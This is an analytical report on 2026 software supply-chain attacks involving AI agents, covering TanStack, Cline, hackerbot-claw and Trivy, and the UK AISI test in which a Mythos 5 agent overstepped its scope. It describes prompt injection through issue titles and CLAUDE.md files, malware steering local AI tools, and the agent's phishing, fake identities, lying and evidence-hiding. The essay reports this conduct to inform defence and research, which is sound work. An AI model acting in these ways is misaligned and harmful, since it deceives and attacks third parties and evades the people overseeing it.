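GitHub has since made the TanStack attack harder to repeat. GitHub says that in June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with others. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code, which now refuses to fetch outsiders' code in the commonly exploited types of workflow unless the project opts out. These defaults protect even projects that don't use SLSA. They don't amount to SLSA Level 3, because neither prevents the build from accessing the signing identity.

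heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also removed the faulty type of workflow, switched off its caches and locked the outside components in its pipeline to exact versions. It planned to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow settings.

### What an accurate record leaves out

A provenance record cannot show that the code that ran was the code the developers intended to run. TanStack's pipeline had a step for publishing packages, but that step never ran. The planted code published the packages from inside the same run. Each affected package contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes that nobody had merged into the main branch. The record still named the right builder and source, because the run had started from that source on that builder.

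Comparing a package with its source would have revealed the extra file. An independent rebuild would also have produced a different result, since it would not have used TanStack's cache. But on npm, a mismatch alone would not have proved an attack.

Provenance also cannot show whether the source code is malicious. In August's attack on keyv, the malicious files were already on the main branch, so the isolation that would have stopped the TanStack attack would not have helped. A Level 3 platform would have built the files and issued accurate provenance for them.

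### The Source Track

Version 1.2 of the standard added a Source Track to cover the steps before the build. It has four levels of its own, set out in SLSA's requirements for producing source:

1. The project keeps its code under version control.
2. The hosting service preserves the history of each protected branch and issues a record for every new revision, including who made the change, when, and which rules were in force.
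3. The service continuously enforces the organisation's chosen rules, such as a requirement that tests pass. If enforcement lapses, the organisation can claim the rule again only from a new revision onwards.
4. Two trusted people have to agree to every change on a protected branch.

Level 4 might have kept the keyv attackers off the main branch, and users' tools could have rejected a release whose source record showed no second approval. Level 4 would not have helped TanStack, because the malicious code never reached the main branch and the source record for the released revision would still have looked clean.

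The malicious commit in the TanStack case listed its author as "claude", with an invented GitHub address. TanStack says this was not the real Claude, Anthropic's model. Git lets people enter any author name, but at Source Level 2 the hosting service attributes a change only to the account that submitted it, so Level 2 would have shown which account submitted the malicious commit.

SLSA lists three ways to defeat review that the standard does not currently address: two trusted people can conspire, a reviewer can mistake a harmful change for a harmless one, or a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. In the XZ case, Lasse Collin probably made one of the two reviewer mistakes with a change from Jia Tan.

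### Checks on the record, and the failed runs

Provenance protects users only if someone checks it against what they expect. A registry can check it when a developer uploads a package, and an installer can check it before installing one. Either can refuse the package if the provenance is missing or names the wrong repository, branch, builder or build instructions.

Such checks stop several real attacks even at Level 2. Someone who registers a public package under the same name as a company's internal one can't produce provenance from the company's repository. Neither can a worm that uploads packages from a developer's laptop with a stolen token, so the checks block it if the packages normally have provenance and the user's tools require it. Few organisations can check the records of all the packages they depend on, so SLSA also defines a signed summary in which a trusted verifier reports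 that it has checked an artifact. Others can then rely on that result.

TanStack's malicious packages would have passed every check of this kind. The planted code broke the project's tests, so both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm during those runs. Test failures are routine, but a failed run should never release packages, so this was a warning sign outside the provenance records. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

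SLSA says an alert on such releases could have shortened users' exposure by hours. That seems too optimistic if it refers to detection alone, because the outside researcher published an analysis within half an hour. According to TanStack's timeline, the first packages reached npm eight seconds before the first run failed, so no alert about the failure could have stopped them. The second set arrived about five and a half minutes later. Someone who reacted at once, or a program that automatically cancelled the remaining run, might have prevented that half of the releases.

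The warning also depended on the attackers' carelessness. TanStack considers the broken tests lucky and thinks more careful attackers could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. It also complains that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing, so once a project has set it up, any code in the workflow can publish. An approval step would have been more dependable. Staged publishing, which npm introduced the same month, adds that step for projects that turn it on.

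### A coding agent with permission to commit

The TanStack attackers began with less access than most coding agents have. An agent that is only allowed to propose changes can still open a pull request, and a badly configured project may run the agent's code with far greater privileges than anyone intended. The post-mortem contains no evidence that an AI agent took part in this attack, and the forged author name does not show that one did.

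An agent with legitimate commit rights would not need to exploit any of the three weaknesses. Suppose it adds a harmful line to the date library and the project's rules let it merge the change. The pipeline builds the new revision in isolation and signs a record with the correct repository, revision, builder and instructions. Users' tools check the record against the expected values and accept the package with the harmful line in it, even though every safeguard in the Build Track has worked properly.

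The Source Track could stop this at Level 4, but only if the organisation applies the two-person rule to the agent. The standard's requirements allow trusted robots to be exempted from the rule, but its list of threats recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write, and warns about people who control both their own account and a bot that can approve changes. The stricter advice suits a language-model agent better, because such an agent hardly meets the standard's conditions for a trusted robot.

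If nobody stops the change, provenance makes it much easier to trace. An investigator who finds the harmful package can read the revision from its provenance record, then find the change, the account that submitted it and any other artifacts that the project built from the same code. If the agent was working under a developer's account, the investigator can trace the change only to the developer, unless the agent's operator has kept logs of its sessions. Giving each agent its own account would avoid this problem.

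The prospect of being traced also discourages people from misconduct. SLSA lists this as a benefit of Level 2, which it says deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. An AI agent has no job to lose. Its operator has reasons to be careful, but if the agent is spreading covertly, the operator doesn't know what it is doing.

Provenance makes some covert methods harder, such as altering a package during a local build on a maintainer's computer. If the project releases only through an isolated pipeline, and users' tools reject packages without the right provenance record, the altered package will not install. The agent would have to put its change in the repository instead, where the history preserves it and a reviewer might see it.

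## AI agents inside the pipeline: Cline and hackerbot-claw, 2026

Three months before the TanStack attack, somebody reached the release pipeline of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent with more than five million installations. The method was similar, but the intruder got in through a second AI agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude. Cline's maintainers had added it on 21 December 2025 to sort and answer new issues, the public messages in which GitHub users report bugs and ask for features.

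### From a bug report to Cline's publishing credentials

Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could run any command on the build machine. In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a title worded as an instruction could get the agent to install a package of an attacker's choice, which would then run the attacker's code. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude complied every time.

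According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent's workflow had permission only to read the code and write to issues. But, as at TanStack, the workflow shared a cache with a release pipeline, which published Cline's nightly test versions. Code running alongside the agent could use the cache to reach that pipeline's publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's normal releases.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer to that report or to several later messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but somebody had already exploited the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public archives of GitHub activity and an AI investigation tool, and found that an unknown account had copied Khan's publicly visible test and tried it on the real project on 28 January. Khan had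 noticed odd failures in the nightly pipeline over the following days.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

### The release of 17 February

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands there. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and withdrew support for the bad one.

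*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which is roughly the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 per eight hours. The number of affected people was probably lower, because automated scanners and repeated builds also download packages. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

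Likhith warned that OpenClaw, a harness, could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it normally keeps a background service running with wide access to the computer. Plate points out that the malicious release installed OpenClaw but neither installed nor started this service, and considers the impact low. Plate's point seems decisive. Even if OpenClaw had been running, it would still have needed access to a model.

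Nobody has publicly explained the motive. Plate thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Bargury thinks it was closer to a research demonstration than a malicious campaign, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the account behind the January attack had just been testing a repository that the software company New Relic had apparently set up for bug hunters. This is plausible, but it assumes the same person stole the token in January and used it in February. A researcher could also have proved the point without installing software on strangers' computers. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes another researcher, Yuval Zacharia, who raised the more worrying possibility that an attacker who could send prompts to the installed agent could control the computer without writing any malware. There is no sign that anyone tried this.

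Three AI agents were involved, counting Cline itself, but as far as anyone knows a person arranged the attack. The Claude-based agent followed a stranger's instruction and had no part in choosing what to publish. OpenClaw was a different agent from a different developer, and the release contained no instructions for it to install itself anywhere else.

### hackerbot-claw's targets

Ten days later, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the pipelines of well-known open-source projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. It needed no special access, because anyone can open an issue or a pull request on a public project. In most cases it exploited workflows that used the project's permissions to run an outsider's code or to execute a file or branch name as a command.

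The table combines Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, with later accounts.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security | Code ran; an attacker used a stolen token to take over the repository |
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Code ran and sent out a token that could change the repository; nobody has established whether the attacker used it |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Code ran |
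| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Code ran and added a harmless branch |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | An injected command started but failed |
| Ambient Code's platform | A Claude-based reviewer refused the injected instructions |
| Datadog's monitoring agent | A Claude-based triage agent refused the injected instructions |

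Published counts differ. Sharma's article puts the successes at "at least 4", 5 and "at least 6" of seven targets in different places, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) also gives five. The table suggests that the number depends on what counts as a success. Code certainly ran at four projects. Microsoft's is a fifth if one accepts the indirect evidence, and RustPython is a sixth if a failed command counts. Datadog's monitoring agent is an eighth target that Sharma left out. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, counted activity in nine repositories, including 16 pull requests.

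### The damage to Trivy

Companies use Trivy to check their own software for security flaws, often automatically in their pipelines. The attacker made Trivy's repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted years of releases. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that 97 releases were deleted, while InfoQ reports 178. Pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

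The hackerbot-claw account may not have stolen the token. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* found that a different account had attacked the same workflow about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began, and had probably obtained the token within minutes. A Trivy maintainer who examined the audit logs thinks the same attacker used both accounts.

Aqua Security, like Cline, didn't revoke all the credentials the attacker had stolen. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), credentials that were still valid let an attacker publish a malicious Trivy release on 19 March. In *20 Days Later* (2026), BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that the attacker used the token stolen in February.

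The automated pipeline of Homebrew, a program for installing software, then spread the release further. Homebrew's bot detected the new version and proposed it as an update. The tests passed, and Homebrew merged the update 90 minutes later without human review, according to BoostSecurity. Homebrew's pipeline copied the malicious program, so the program didn't have to copy itself to reach Homebrew's users. Neither Aqua Security nor BoostSecurity reports that an AI agent carried out the March attack.

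### The evidence that hackerbot-claw was autonomous

Sharma's description of the attacker as "an autonomous bot" rests largely on the account's own profile, and some of what the account wrote about itself was apparently untrue. On 28 February it announced that it had revoked Trivy's stolen token to keep the project safe. The maintainers' logs, summarised in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026), show that about 20 hours later somebody used a compromised token to delete the releases.

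The timing gives some independent evidence of automation. Cohen found that the account once copied a project and uploaded changes to the copy 11 seconds later. The account also tested one project's workflows in cycles of about a minute. But an ordinary script can work that fast too, so the timing is only weak evidence that a model was choosing the targets.

Cohen concludes in the summary that it was "highly likely" that the agent operated autonomously, but in the closing assessment that a human operator used a language model to carry out the work. The closing assessment fits the evidence better. Somebody manually started the account's profile updates ten times, in four sessions that looked like one person's working hours, and made the updates less frequent soon after the Trivy attack. Cohen also thought the choice of prominent targets suggested human judgement, though a model could have made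 the same choice.

Based on the public evidence, a person probably directed a model that did much of the technical work. Hackerbot-claw's session logs would confirm or refute this, but nobody has published them. No published account reports that the agent installed a copy of itself on any machine it reached.

### The agents that refused

Ambient Code used a Claude-based agent to review each pull request. The agent read CLAUDE.md, a file containing the project's instructions for Anthropic's coding tool. hackerbot-claw's pull request replaced this file with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude identified the attack within 82 seconds, refused, and warned the maintainers not to merge. Twelve minutes later the account tried again with instructions disguised as project policy, and Claude refused those too.

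Datadog's triage agent, which also used Claude, rejected the instructions in two malicious issues, one to label every open issue and the other to edit the file that determines who must review changes.

Sharma overstates the case in writing that Claude's detection was the only defence that held. By Sharma's account, Ambient Code's agent could only read pull requests and issues and post comments, so it could not have committed anything even if it had followed the instructions, though it could perhaps still have posted the false approval. At Datadog, rules protecting the repository held after the attacker's code had run.

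The refusals are still encouraging, but Claude complied in Khan's tests. Those tests used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the request looked like a routine setup step, whereas hackerbot-claw's requests were more obviously improper. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the request.

Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. If the attempts were independent, 21.7% would mean a success rate of about 0.24% per attempt. They also report that more than 10,000 public workflows used the same Claude component as Cline and Datadog. At a 0.24% success rate, one attempt against each of 10,000 workflows would succeed about 24 times. This is only an illustration, because real workflows differ and Anthropic has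 since released newer models, but it shows why a model that resists almost every attempt is still poor protection when attempts cost almost nothing.

### Malware that uses the AI tools already on a machine

Malware can also instruct an AI agent it finds on a victim's computer. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. According to Snyk, the installation scripts started Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool or Amazon Q with their permission checks turned off, and used them to search for data and send it out.

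The malicious Trivy extension did much the same with five AI tools. According to Cohen, the first version used a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a compliance investigation. The second version told the agent to put what it found in a new repository under the developer's account, where the upload would look like normal work. Nobody has found a public repository with the name that version specified, and there are no figures for how many people installed the extension, so it is unclear whether the method ever worked.

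Attackers have less to program this way, and a security scanner detects a legitimate tool running. But the tool has to be installed and logged in, and its model has to comply. Cohen asserts that agents simply execute such requests when their permission checks are turned off. Without those checks, the agent no longer asks the user for approval, but the model can still refuse, as Claude did at Ambient Code.

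Later Shai-Hulud worms changed tools' settings so that they would restart when someone opened an infected project. Such a change may work without involving the model. The tool's ordinary software presumably acts on the setting before the model has read anything, so a cautious model would not prevent the attack.

### Why instructions travel easily, and what limits them

A 2,000-word prompt is only about 12 kilobytes, roughly a sixtieth of the size of the main file in the ChainDrop worm. Everyone who copies a repository also gets any file of instructions in it, and such a file contains no program for a malware scanner to recognise.

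To spread the text further, though, agents that read it would have to copy it somewhere else, and they would need permission to write there. In an invented example, each agent that obeys the text proposes it to 10 other repositories, a quarter of them merge it, and 5% of those that merge it have an agent that reads and obeys it. Each obeying agent would then lead to 10 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125 others on average, so the spread would soon stop. It would keep growing only if this number were above one. Wider permissions, less review and more compliant models would all raise the number.

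The text is also easy to find once someone looks, because it has to be readable by a model and a maintainer can usually read it too. On a project where nobody reads what agents change, it may go unnoticed for some time.

No published account of these attacks describes injected instructions that told an agent to pass them on. The instructions were to steal data, commit vandalism or install a package. People were probably behind all of them, although a model may have written hackerbot-claw's. An AI agent under test in the UK did write its own injected instructions in July 2026.

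### Giving agents fewer rights

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the rights its task requires. Cline's triage agent did not need to run commands or edit files, and Khan advised limiting it to reading files and making the necessary calls to GitHub. This would very probably have stopped the attack, because the agent could not have carried out the instructions in the injected title even if it had tried.

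Cline had restricted the agent's permissions on GitHub. Its mistake was letting the agent run commands on a machine that shared a cache with the release pipeline. Assessing an agent's reach therefore requires checking which other systems its machine can affect, as well as which permissions the agent has.

Hamsen and colleagues give an example of a much safer design. An agent reads a pull request's title from one file and writes a single category to another. An ordinary program then checks that the category is one of three permitted words before applying it as a label, and only that last step has a GitHub token. A successful prompt injection could at worst produce the wrong label.

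This design suits sorting and labelling, but a coding agent has to change files and run tests, so limits on what happens to its work afterwards matter more. At Datadog, the attacker's code ran in a workflow that could write to the repository, but company-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch and stopped automated workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker managed only to add the harmless branch.

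Detection was less useful at Datadog. Its AI-based scanner raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request, but the workflow had already run the attacker's command, which happened to fail. A second attempt succeeded 18 minutes later, and Datadog merged a fix that afternoon. Automatically disabling the workflow after the first alert could have prevented the second attempt.

### Keeping public text away from release secrets

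The shared cache was the only known route from the agent's machine to the publishing credentials. Cline stopped using it in its release pipeline on 9 February. Khan also advised using separate package names and credentials for nightly versions, so that someone who stole the nightly credentials couldn't publish a normal release.

Cline was already using trusted publishing before the attack, according to registry records that Plate and Likhith examined, although Snyk says it switched afterwards. Cline had also left publishing with a stored token enabled, and the attacker used that method. Disabling it would have prevented the release of 17 February, because trusted publishing uses credentials that last minutes, and one stolen in January would have been useless three weeks later. An attacker might still have been able to publish from inside the nightly pipeline in January, as attackers later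 did from TanStack's.

Version 2.3.0 also lacked the provenance that earlier releases had, which helped StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flag it within 14 minutes. Users' installation tools could have rejected it for the same reason. A one-day waiting period would also have kept the release off most machines.

### Reviewing agent settings as code

Changing a file that guides an agent's behavior can have as much effect as changing the program the agent is working on. If the malicious version of Ambient Code's CLAUDE.md had been merged, every later Claude session on the project would have loaded it. Sharma reports that Claude recommended requiring a maintainer's approval for any change to the file, along with automatic checks of its contents.

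However, approval before merging would not have prevented the attack itself, because Ambient Code's workflow loaded CLAUDE.md from the attacker's pull request. The agent read the new instructions before any maintainer could reject them. To prevent such an attack, the workflow also has to load its instructions from the approved branch and treat the proposed file only as text to examine.

Code review is weakest against malware that changes settings directly on a developer's computer, because those changes don't go through a pull request. Protection then depends on whether the tool requires approval before running anything from a project's settings, and on keeping publishing credentials off the computer.

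## An AI agent tries to get malicious code merged: the UK test of July 2026

People were probably behind the attacks on Cline, Trivy and the other projects. But in July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project although nobody had told it to. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the agent's hacking skills at the time.

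### The test and its conditions

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI ran the test 122 times, with seven models and two ranges. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

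Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's came from one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 19 actions came mainly from one agent pursuing one plan, so the total makes the problem look more scattered than it was.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access for downloading tools, so they didn't have to escape from anything to reach GitHub. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses of a model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task description, which made the challenge look impossible to solve within the permitted scope. Some agents went outside the scope even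 with the right instructions, so this error can't be the whole explanation.

### Thirty-four hours on one project

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the most serious run. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with its task and found a repository that it wrongly took to be part of the challenge. It then submitted malicious code there in a pull request, described the change as a fix for a crash, and said it had reviewed the change and thought it was ready to merge.

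When this didn't work, the agent tried other ways to get the code accepted. It filed a bug report containing a prompt injection for the maintainers' AI coding tools. It emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent files through an online transfer service. It also imitated a bot in a message telling whichever AI agent read it next that the pull request had been approved. TechSpot reports that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

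One of these attempts got further than the pull request. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code in the bug report ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

Another GitHub user then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it. It also rewrote its code's history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It posted an endorsement from a second account, planning to time the comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. The agent also considered returning under a new identity.

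The sequence lasted about 34 hours. Like hackerbot-claw's attacks, it required GitHub accounts but no rights over the repository. Getting the accounts took some effort, since GitHub tries to keep bots out. The agent got round some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

### Who refused the code, and what alerted AISI

AISI says a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. The Record credits the user who posted the warning with identifying the malware. Both accounts can be right, but it isn't clear whether the maintainer had recognized the code as malicious before the warning appeared.

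AISI learned of the attack from its own security monitoring, not from GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this was strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Staff soon found the pull request, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

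By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July. General network monitoring caught it, and the agents' actions were not monitored as they happened. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have learned of the activity only from a complaint. The attempt was therefore better hidden from the people running the agent than from its targets, who could at least read the pull request.

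AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

### Notes that passed from one agent to another

The agent's malicious code was a means of breaking into the network it had been told to attack, and there is no sign that the agent tried to install its weights or its harness anywhere. A less prominent part of the incident is more relevant to self-propagation.

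One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. AISI had isolated the runs from one another, but all of them could reach GitHub. The Record also reports that agents shared credentials, and that one wrote rules asking the others not to use up a shared allowance of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol was less cooperative; according to TechSpot, one of its two actions was to break into a GitHub account that another agent had created.

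Instructions thus passed from agent to agent through a public platform without a person relaying them. This is necessary for spreading by instructions, but not sufficient. AISI had started all of these agents and given them the same challenge, so the messages didn't cause any additional agent to run. For the instructions to propagate, an agent working for somebody else would have had to follow them. Mythos 5 did attempt this with the prompt injection in its bug report, apparently without success, but the injection only contained instructions for the reader's coding agent to run a script, with none to pass anything on.

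### What the model made of the people it targeted

AISI cautioned in August that it couldn't tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The agent had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had good reason to think these people were part of the range, its behaviour would look much less alarming.

AISI's researchers later tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long-running agent periodically condenses its work so far into a summary, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request, removed words such as "persona" and "sim", and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and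 that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it direct questions about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit prohibition clearly had far more effect than the clarifications.

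Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the repository's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target. Many human developers have such files. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake environment. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been reasoning badly, some of its mistakes would probably have suggested that the maintainer was real.

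Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Their evidence for the behaviour is better. It relies heavily on what the model wrote about itself, but it also includes the trials in which the model kept attacking, which don't depend on what it wrote.

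### Other models in simulated tests

The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope. When a model didn't go through with an attack, they also recorded the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
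| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These percentages aren't estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because every simulation began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which gave the model a reason to look elsewhere. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since that model usually ran out of room for text before the test ended.

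GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might deliver one if that were easier. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. Such barriers evidently help, although the agent in the real incident got past them.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of the runs analysed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better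 alignment. That seems right, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not do so otherwise.

By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its two predecessors. In 89% of runs, the model also wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. This offers little comfort, because in the incident itself Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

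AISI has given the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for outside review, but METR does not seem to have published one yet. The two detailed analyses so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model.

### How much of the blame belongs to the test

Willison was most surprised that AISI had let the agents act on the open internet. With the classifiers off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI largely concedes the point about internet access, saying it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

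The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a different criticism in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. He read the exact prompt and thinks the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, like a genie granting a badly worded wish.

The later experiments partly support him. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 trials, so AISI could probably have prevented the attack with a clearer prompt. But the loophole argument works less well for the clarifications. A person who knew the maintainer was a stranger and the internet was real wouldn't need to be told not to send that stranger malware. Mythos 5 could state the relevant facts when asked, but it attacked anyway. The genie comparison also leaves out the lies the agent told after the public warning, which nothing in the task called for.

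According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. Little in the published record supports that idea in this case. A public body disclosed the attack, blamed it partly on its own safeguards, and had to contact GitHub and the people affected and help clean up, which was in effect an apology.

The test conditions limit how far the results apply to ordinary coding agents. Most of those agents run with their developers' filters on, and they are writing software, not trying to break into a network. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But coding agents are commonly given internet access and hard tasks, and their users may be no more careful than AISI was to list everything the agents must not do.

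### The resemblance to XZ Utils

Mythos 5 used the same kind of social pressure as the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor. In both cases, invented people spoke up for a contributor, and the attacker gave a misleading explanation when somebody noticed a problem. AISI said it had never before seen an AI agent direct deception this severe at a real person without prompting.

The attackers differed most in patience. Jia Tan did useful work for well over a year before getting the right to publish releases, whereas the agent used a new account with no record to ask a stranger to merge malicious code, and the accounts supporting it were just as new. The XZ attackers also pressured a tired maintainer who needed help, while the agent could offer only a fix for a crash. The agent hid its malicious code less well, putting it in the pull request, where a suspicious reader could find it.

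The July incident therefore shows that an AI agent can think of these tactics and carry them out by itself, but not that it can earn trust or keep up a false identity under scrutiny for months. The agent's short campaign failed at the point where Jia Tan had succeeded. But it took very little effort compared with Jia Tan's two and a half years of work, and an agent that fails on one project can still try another.

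### How far code review can be relied on

Code review worked in July against an attacker that was actively trying to manipulate the reviewer. Experiments on how often reviewers notice flaws are less reassuring. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers didn't necessarily do better.

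*Less Is More*, an experiment with 150 participants by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. These results fit the July incident, in which an unknown account was pressing for a quick merge and people had good reason to be suspicious. They also fit XZ, where Lasse Collin apparently missed a tiny but damaging error in a change from somebody he trusted.

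These experiments used ordinary programming mistakes, and a deliberate attacker would try to choose something harder to see. But real maintainers know their code much better than hired reviewers do. The results are evidence that one careful reader will miss some flaws, but they are not a good estimate of how many malicious changes get through.

Even if maintainers catch most malicious pull requests, an agent that can easily try many projects may still get its code merged into one. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers catch 95% of malicious pull requests and that an agent tries 20 unrelated projects. The chance that at least one accepts the code is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Refusals would leave a public record, so later maintainers might learn of the earlier attempts, but only if somebody connected the agent's accounts.

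As agents write more code, reviewers are less likely to read it carefully. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments had become much rarer and that the busiest accounts mostly went without human review. Comments may have become rarer partly because the code has improved. But a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless changes from an agent is in much the same position as Collin was with Jia Tan.

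AI reviewers can check every change for security problems without getting tired. The models at Ambient Code and Datadog rejected instructions addressed to them, but finding a well-disguised flaw in a program is a different skill. A reviewer that reads text from strangers can also be attacked through that text, and Mythos 5 wrote its prompt injection for such tools. An AI reviewer therefore seems useful for flagging suspicious changes but much less suitable as the only approval a change needs.

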